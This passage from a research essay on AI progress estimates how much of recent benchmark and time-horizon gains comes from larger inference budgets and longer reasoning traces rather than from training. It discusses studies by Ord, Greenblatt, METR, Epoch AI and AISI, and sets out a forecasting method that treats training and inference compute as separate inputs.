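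An exchange rate between inference and training compute gives a rough check on the even split. At a rate of 1.5, a 30-fold increase in tokens is worth about ten times the training compute. That would account for the entire gain, leaving nothing for better training at equal length. But the rate comes from other models and techniques, so this is only a reason to look more closely.

### Ord's comparison at equal length

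In October 2025, Ord reanalysed the same data and the same pair of Claude models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against its output tokens on a logarithmic axis and drew a straight line through them. He then measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the line at its own token count. That gap is the gain from training when both models write equally long answers. The rest of the gain comes from extending Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output to its longest traces.

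MATH level 5 is the hardest fifth of difficulty levels in MATH, and OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems for the AIME competition. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Training, at equal length | Longer traces | Share from longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Much of the disagreement with Ho and Berg is about where to count the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes with long traces off. On MATH level 5, the traces were up to 30 times as long and added 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, answers two to three times as long are worth 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training would raise training's share from 6 points to between 12 and 15 out of 34, which is fairly close to half. Ord's method, which counts them as inference,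 is better for forecasters because users pay for those tokens too.

The percentages still come from one pair of models from one company, and from three benchmarks in mathematics and science, where long reasoning traces help most. Ho and Berg found little benefit from reasoning on tests of creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement.

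Anthropic hasn't confirmed which model it started from. Ord argues that a better starting model would only strengthen his case, because part of the gap at equal length would then come from something other than reinforcement learning. He is right about reinforcement learning, but a better starting model is also a product of training, and it might also have made the long traces more useful.

Fitting straight lines matters most on OTIS Mock AIME. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a point gained near either end is a bigger improvement than a point in the middle. Suppose the older model scores 5%, and the newer one scores 9% with traces of the same length and 54% with its longest traces. Measured in percentage points, training accounts for 8% of the gain. It accounts for about 20% on a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers and turns a standard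 S-curve into a straight line. Ord accepts that straight lines exaggerate the ratio of inference's contribution to training's here, but he found that training's contribution was still much smaller when he used S-curves.

The hardest problem is that training makes the long traces useful. Ord measures the gain from training first, at the older model's trace length, and then the gain from longer traces. One could instead start by measuring how much the older model gains from 30 times as many tokens. His data don't include that test, but the gain may be small, since a vote over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only about 4 points. If the older Claude had also gained 4 points on MATH level 5, training would account for the other 30. The 82% is therefore best read as the share of the gain that users have to pay for with every answer, not as a gain the older model could have had without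 the training.

By that measure, training added relatively little cost, and inference added a lot. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that the added training was about 1% of the total training cost, while each answer cost 30 times as much. Training gains can't stay this cheap for long either, so some of them were also a one-off. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute increases the total training cost by only 9%, but once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were already equal for Grok 4 by July 2025.

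### Larger tasks and higher spending

Ord's benchmarks have fixed questions, so longer traces mean more spending on the same work. But many recent gains are on long tasks that earlier models couldn't do at all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that a larger task naturally takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. He proposes measuring the cost of the model's work as a share of what a human would cost for the same task. Only an increase in that share would count as inference scaling.

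Here is an invented example, with tokens at $15 per million and human work at $100 an hour:

| Case | Human time for the task | Tokens | Cost of the model | Cost of a human | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | 200,000 | $3 | $100 | 3% |
| Newer model, longer task | 10 hours | 2 million | $30 | $1,000 | 3% |
| Newer model, same task | 1 hour | 2 million | $30 | $100 | 30% |

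The newer model uses ten times as many tokens in both cases. On the ten-hour task, it still costs 3% of what a person would, and a later model could repeat the improvement on a hundred-hour task without becoming less competitive. On the one-hour task, its cost rises to 30% of a person's, and another tenfold increase in tokens would make it three times as expensive as a person.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 left the share unchanged, with exceptions such as the work that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with made-up data, so they are not evidence for it. His argument also does not overturn Ord's result for the two Claude models. A MATH problem takes a person as long as it did before, so using 30 times as many tokens at the same price per token raises the share 30-fold.

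For longer tasks, the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord read hourly costs off a METR chart of time horizon against spending. At its time horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost about $350 per hour of human work replaced, compared with about $120 per hour for a human software engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord concluded that unsustainable growth in inference compute was driving part of the growth in time horizons.

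He called this moderate evidence. It came from a few models, and some of their prices were estimates. Greenblatt added that METR's chart shows what happens when the software cuts an agent off early. An agent that works to a small budget from the start might do much better, and Ord agreed that the chart can therefore overstate the cost of short horizons.

A later analysis on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...* (2026), applied Greenblatt's measure to METR's individual runs. Successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon cost roughly 3% as much as a human, with no upward trend across models. The analysis also faulted Ord's method for dividing the budget needed for the longest tasks by a shorter time horizon. GPT-5 completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10.

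The most useful test in the LessWrong analysis counts a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of human pay. The time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, with no limit or a limit of 1/32. Even if the limit caused the whole difference, spending above it would account for only about 9% of the growth, measured in doublings. The test could miss growth in spending below the limit, but the flat 3% share makes that less likely.

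Successful runs may be cheaper than failed ones, however, and including failed runs raised the share for o1-preview, o1 and o3, though not for most other models. The costs are estimates based on token totals and list prices, and METR used different agent software for different models. These weaknesses affect the 3% figure more than the absence of a trend, which matters more here. A constant share in dollars still allows some growth in FLOP, because chips have become cheaper. At 3%, developers could spend about 33 times as much before a model cost as much as a person, so a large one-off gain is possible on top of the existing rate of progress.

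### Progress at a fixed budget

On tests with fixed questions, one can ask how fast scores would have risen had the cost of running the test stayed the same. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted two equations:

log-odds of the score = a + b × date

log-odds of the score = a′ + b′ × date + c × log(cost of the test)

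If b′ is much smaller than b, much of the progress coincided with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, b′ was about half of b. On OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, controlling for cost made much less difference.

This looks like the reverse of Ord's result, in which OTIS Mock AIME depended most on longer traces. However, Ord compared token counts for two models, while Gundlach and colleagues compared dollars across many. A small reasoning model with long traces can cost as much as a large model with short answers, so holding cost fixed doesn't hold trace length fixed. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped more on mathematics and software, without directly raising the cost of each answer. Their sample for SWE-bench Verified also has only 19 models.

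Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, it takes about one and a half to two years to offset a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer. Some of the decline comes from cheaper chips and more competition among sellers. They attribute about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, and at that rate it takes about three years to cut the compute itself 30-fold. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Falling prices therefore make existing capabilities affordable later, but they don't show that new ones will arrive without higher spending.

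Epoch AI made a similar point in its reply to Ord. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later if prices kept falling tenfold a year. Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's traces. The developer pays for those traces once, and the smaller model may then need fewer tokens. Inference compute can therefore become training compute, which makes it harder to justify treating the two as permanently separate. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the price of real work may be falling more slowly.

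Models kept improving at equal token counts after the first reasoning models. The number of tokens needed to reach 27% on FrontierMath fell. According to Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, o3 also needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. He attributes this to more reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 may have had other improvements too.

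A stricter test allows no written reasoning. Epoch AI notes that the amount of reasoning that models can do within a single forward pass seems to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Longer reasoning traces can't cause a trend in such data, but the test also excludes any gains from training that made long traces more useful.

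### The faster trend since reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. In Epoch AI's fit to data from September 2026, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 a year up to February 2025. The latest record in that data, Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026, is almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models.

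A one-time increase in spending per question would cause a jump, and progress would then return to its old pace. The fitted lines show a jump of about 5 points in September 2024. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the older line would have been, so roughly three quarters of the lead came from the faster pace. Something must have kept growing or improving, which could be trace length or the quality of training. *OckBench* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the outputs of reasoning models were growing about fivefold a year, but the index can't be used to separate the effect of longer traces from that of better training.

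Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. On these three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and has little data from before reasoning models. The report notes that inference compute, reinforcement learning and reasoning traces all grew within the same few months.

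The timing of the acceleration might have helped to separate them, but the estimates conflict. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the change in the index in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. For METR's time horizons, it cites a change in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, places that change in February or March 2024 and finds several non-reasoning models on the faster trend. If the earlier dates are right, long traces can't have started the acceleration. But the estimates for METR's trend differ by more than half a year, so the timing is weak evidence about the cause.

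### Data that would settle the split

Estimates of inference compute's share of the progress run from about a tenth, for spending above the limit on METR's tasks, to nine tenths, for longer traces on OTIS Mock AIME. A laboratory could narrow this range by saving copies of one pre-trained model after increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and running every copy at the same series of token budgets. The results would show how much each round of training adds at equal length, and whether it also makes performance rise faster with length or keep rising to greater lengths. The laboratory would also need to run the original model at the same budgets, using whichever method works best for it, including voting, to show what inference compute can do without the training.

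Ord points out that outsiders can't do this with released models, because each generation also contains other improvements. DeepSeek's open models V3 and R1 don't give a clean comparison either, because V3 had already learned from the outputs of an earlier version of R1, as Ho and Berg note. The comparison would also have to cover many kinds of task, since *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, found that gains from larger token budgets vary sharply between benchmarks.

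For long tasks, testers would need to publish the tokens, cost and human working time for every run, including failures, and tell each agent its budget in advance. They could then plot the longest task a model can complete at 1%, 3% or 30% of the human cost. If newer models can complete longer tasks at the same percentage, the progress doesn't depend on higher relative spending. If they can do so only at higher percentages, the trend will slow once developers or their customers stop paying more.

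## How the inference budget changes measured trends and forecasts

Testers who track progress usually give every model the same token budget, which can hide part of the improvement between models. For example, if an older model stops making progress after a million tokens and a newer one can make good use of 50 million, a cap of two million greatly reduces the newer model's measured performance without affecting the older model's. The measured trend is then flatter than it would be with a higher cap. AISI measured this effect by running successive models over a wide range of budgets.

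### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published in June 2026 by Jessica McFadyen and four colleagues, tests three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also reuses AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. In the first, AISI ran ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model exploits a security flaw to find a hidden string, with up to 50 million tokens per task. In the second, The Last Ones, AISI gave five models up to 100 million tokens to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

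On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs per task. In five of these runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The budgets count all the tokens a model reads and writes.

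The results form a capability curve, which shows the average score runs have reached after using a given number of tokens. The table shows the average gain, in points, from raising the budget from the largest that other testers commonly use to the study's limit. The last column divides the gain without feedback by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Limit in the study | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Gain per tenfold increase, without feedback |
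|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

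TerminalBench's gain looks small only because other testers already allow 7.3 million tokens. It gained nearly as much as FrontierMath per tenfold increase in tokens, but both figures are rough. The range of token budgets on TerminalBench was too narrow for a precise figure, while the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems and its gains varied widely between models. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

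McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points, equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. On TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, no model's curve was flat at the budget limit. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models flattened early, while the newer models mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, all six models' curves flattened within 16,000 tokens. AISI links this to weak feedback, since a model giving medical advice has little to check its answer against.

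McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on individual tasks to see what had improved. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks, and they solved such tasks more reliably on all of these except HealthBench. But newer models used significantly fewer tokens on only four of the six, and FrontierMath was not one of the four. Epoch AI found a large drop in the tokens needed for a fixed FrontierMath score, so the 12 FrontierMath problems in McFadyen and colleagues' study may have been too few to show it.

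How a tester divides the budget also affects the trend. Splitting it among ten shorter runs and counting a success if any run succeeded raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from this than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. A trend based on many short runs would therefore show slower progress than one based on single long runs with the same total budget, although six models are too few for a firm estimate.

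### Time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

In July 2026, AISI applied the same idea to time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks. It used the 80% time horizon, which requires a model to succeed four times out of five instead of half the time. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. Older models gained less, so the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher cap.

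A difference like this grows quickly in a forecast. AISI had earlier estimated, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, that time horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months. After a year at these rates, the horizon would be about 12 hours with the lower cap and 240 hours with the higher one, so the gap would have grown from sevenfold to twentyfold. This is only an illustration, because AISI estimated the 4.7-month doubling time and the 60% difference over different periods.

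Fixed caps limit the newest models most because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time humans take on a task with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The token count grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If the cap had been the only limit, a budget 20 times larger would have let the models complete tasks 20 to 70 times as long. The horizon rose only sevenfold, so many failures on long tasks must have had other causes.

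AISI estimated the horizon for a budget of 2.5 million tokens by counting any run that had not succeeded by that point as a failure. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked differently and solved more tasks. The true gain from the larger budget could therefore be smaller than sevenfold, and the difference between the two trends could also change. Greenblatt raised the same problem about METR's spending chart.

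### Feedback that ordinary users can't give

In half of the runs in the June study, models were told when an answer was wrong. A model with this feedback can keep trying until an answer is right and then stop, so its score is close to coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Such feedback is rare in ordinary use, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't give it.

The runs without feedback show that the objection matters a lot on Humanity's Last Exam but little on the other benchmarks with a clear gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Many attempts there were short answers, and allowing more than one submission added 25.2 points with feedback but only 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath, the gain from a larger budget was about the same with or without feedback.

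However, some of the advantage remains without the feedback. In both conditions, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last answer, the results without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. The gains of 8.3 and 11.4 points are therefore probably somewhat higher than a user would get by taking the model's last answer.

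AISI has no runs without feedback for its cybersecurity tests, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 2 to 14 hours depends on feedback. The objection is probably weaker for these tests than for exam questions, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, which makes feedback part of the task.

### Tokens, money or time on the horizontal axis

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that a single score hides both what a model can do and trends that matter for safety. He proposed making plots of performance against compute the normal way to report results, and revising benchmarks to match. He also wants laboratories to allow for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the policies that specify safeguards for dangerous abilities.

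Tokens are the easiest unit to record, and the token count of a finished test never changes. But a token takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and tokens that a model reads are cheaper than those it writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Writing 50 million tokens with Kimi K2.6, a fairly cheap open model, would cost $200 at the $4 per million that Epoch AI reports. Most of the tokens in AISI's longest runs must therefore have been text that the agent read, often more than once.

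Measuring the inference budget in money puts large and small models on the same axis and allows a comparison with human pay. It also gives a cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March study, proposed this as a guide to choosing a budget. By this measure, the best budget is an intermediate one. With a small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive, and with a very large one, most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong.

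For example, AISI suggests that a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens on average with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. Repeating short attempts would use fewer tokens, but only on tasks that the model can finish within 2 million tokens. On tasks that need more, every short attempt would fail.

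Prices are less stable than token counts, and the measured trend depends on whether one tracks the price of a model, a level of quality, or a completed task. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared posted prices for more than 3,000 models. The price of a given model fell by about 10% a year, while the price of a given level of quality fell by about half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. A chart in dollars should therefore state the date of its prices.

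Time is the right axis for a user with a deadline, but it depends on the hardware and how busy that hardware is. It also doesn't measure parallel work, such as the many samples behind o3's higher ARC-AGI score. FLOP would be the best unit for comparing inference with training, but outsiders can't calculate it for models whose size is secret. If testers publish the tokens read and written, the price and the time for every run, readers can choose the axis that suits their question.

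### A forecast with two inputs

With capability curves for several models, a forecaster can treat training and inference compute as separate inputs. One way to do this has five steps:

1. Fix the protocol, including the software around the model, any feedback and the rule for selecting an answer. Coverage is suitable for formal proofs, but a forecast for medical advice needs the score of the answer a user would receive.
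2. Test several existing models at several budgets. Estimate how much the score rises with training compute at a fixed inference budget, and how much it rises with inference compute for a fixed model.
3. Project training compute and affordable inference compute per task separately.
4. Convert the growth in inference compute to training compute with the exchange rate, but only over the range where the curves still rise.
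5. Back-test the method on models released after the data used to fit it.

The second step has to hold the inference budget fixed. If a forecaster fits a line from training compute to past record scores and then adds a term for inference, they count part of the gain twice.

The conversion in the fourth step is:

training-equivalent growth = training OOM + (usable inference OOM / exchange rate)

Suppose training compute grows tenfold and inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. Suppose also that 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute are worth 1 OOM of training compute, an exchange rate within the range of published estimates. The hundredfold increase is then worth 2/1.5, or 1.33, OOM of training compute. Total growth is equivalent to 2.33 OOM of training compute, compared with 1 OOM in a forecast based on training compute alone.

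Now suppose the score stops rising after a tenfold increase in inference compute. Only 1 OOM of the growth is then usable, which is worth 0.67 OOM of training compute, and the total falls to 1.67 OOM. If the model is already at its ceiling, the extra inference compute adds nothing. The table shows the effect of each case on a benchmark score, assuming an S-curve on which each OOM adds about 15 points near 50%.

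| Case | Training-equivalent growth | New score, starting from 40% | New score, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 1 OOM | 55% | 88% |
| Both, with a ceiling after tenfold inference | 1.67 OOM | 64% | 92% |
| Both, without a ceiling | 2.33 OOM | 73% | 94% |

Leaving out inference compute makes the forecast 18 points too low for the benchmark that starts at 40%, but only 6 points too low for the one that starts at 80%. The error shrinks near the top of the scale, so its size also depends on whether the measure has an upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in compute eventually stop mattering for any score with an upper limit, but can matter indefinitely for a measure without one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing at each step of a task. It completes 69-step tasks half the time and 22-step tasks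 80% of the time. Halving the failure rate doubles the task length it can complete at each of these success rates, but raises its success on 22-step tasks only from 80% to 90%.

The ceiling is the hardest part to forecast because training can move it. On FrontierMath, newer models could use larger budgets than older ones, so a ceiling measured on last year's models may be too low for next year's. If a tenfold increase in training compute also makes a model 3.2 times as large, a hundredfold increase in inference FLOP provides only 32 times as many tokens. A ceiling measured in tokens would then take more inference FLOP to reach than it seems.

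A fair back-test uses only what forecasters could have known at the time. AISI's data would allow a small one, which would fit the method to the models released in 2025, predict the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at every budget, and compare the errors with those of a forecast from training compute alone. The method should also beat a simple extension of the trend in record scores, which did well in the 2025 AI Digest survey. Two models are too few to settle the question, and forecasters would have to estimate their training compute. Fogelson and colleagues leave the case where training and inference compute both grow to future work, because researchers still have to define a scaling law that covers both.

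### How much inference compute will be affordable

A laboratory that wants a record score can spend a thousand times the usual amount on inference for a few hundred questions, limited by what it is willing to pay. But a forecast of what AI will do for ordinary users has to account for how much inference compute the world's chips can supply and how many tasks will share it.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Running a model like Kimi K2.6, they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text and produced 1,000. With 128,000 tokens of text per request, as in long agent sessions, the figure falls to 500 million. At that rate, and with the same ratio of reading to writing, the chips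 could complete about 110 million runs a day, each 50 million tokens long. If each run were a hundred times as long, they could complete about one million a day, which is plenty for testing but too few for everyday use.

Epoch AI expects inference capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. If the number of tasks stayed the same, inference compute per task could grow a hundredfold in just under four years. If the number of tasks doubled every year, that growth would take almost nine years. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, faster than supply. That would raise prices, although better and smaller models could offset some of the shortage.

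Newer measurements show faster growth in supply. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. When a model writes text, how fast a chip can read its memory often matters more than how fast it does arithmetic, so FLOP alone can understate the growth. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the compute produced over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Giving each agent more compute would reduce those numbers.

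*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that decline comes from better models, which the forecast already includes under training. Using the whole decline to project how much inference will be affordable would count those improvements twice. The forecast should instead use the price of inference FLOP, which falls more slowly.

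### Forecasting time horizons from training compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is a careful forecast that leaves out inference compute. It assumes that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's compute for training and experiments both grew at steady rates up to 2025. On these assumptions, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

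They checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same algorithms. A tenfold increase in training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Returns to compute showed signs of diminishing, and allowing for this lengthened the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

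Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude inference from their compute figures. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year by taking the growth in time horizons and subtracting the part that training compute explains, so any gain from longer reasoning traces or larger token budgets counts as algorithmic progress. This matters little while inference compute grows in step with training compute, but it becomes a problem if growth in training compute slows and developers respond by using more inference compute on each task.

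In the constructed case, with their estimate for training compute, 1 OOM of growth would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and 2.33 OOM would make it about 11 times as long. With a ceiling after a tenfold increase in inference compute, it would become 5.7 times as long. These figures use an exchange rate from other tasks, and METR's software tasks may respond less to extra tokens than AISI's cybersecurity tasks do. Fogelson and colleagues describe the returns on METR's measure as sharply diminishing.

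Supply limits how long extra inference compute could make up for a training slowdown. If it takes 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace one of training compute, each task needs about 32 times as much inference compute for every missing order of magnitude of training compute. If capacity grew 3.4-fold a year and the number of tasks stayed constant, this increase would use up almost three years of growth.
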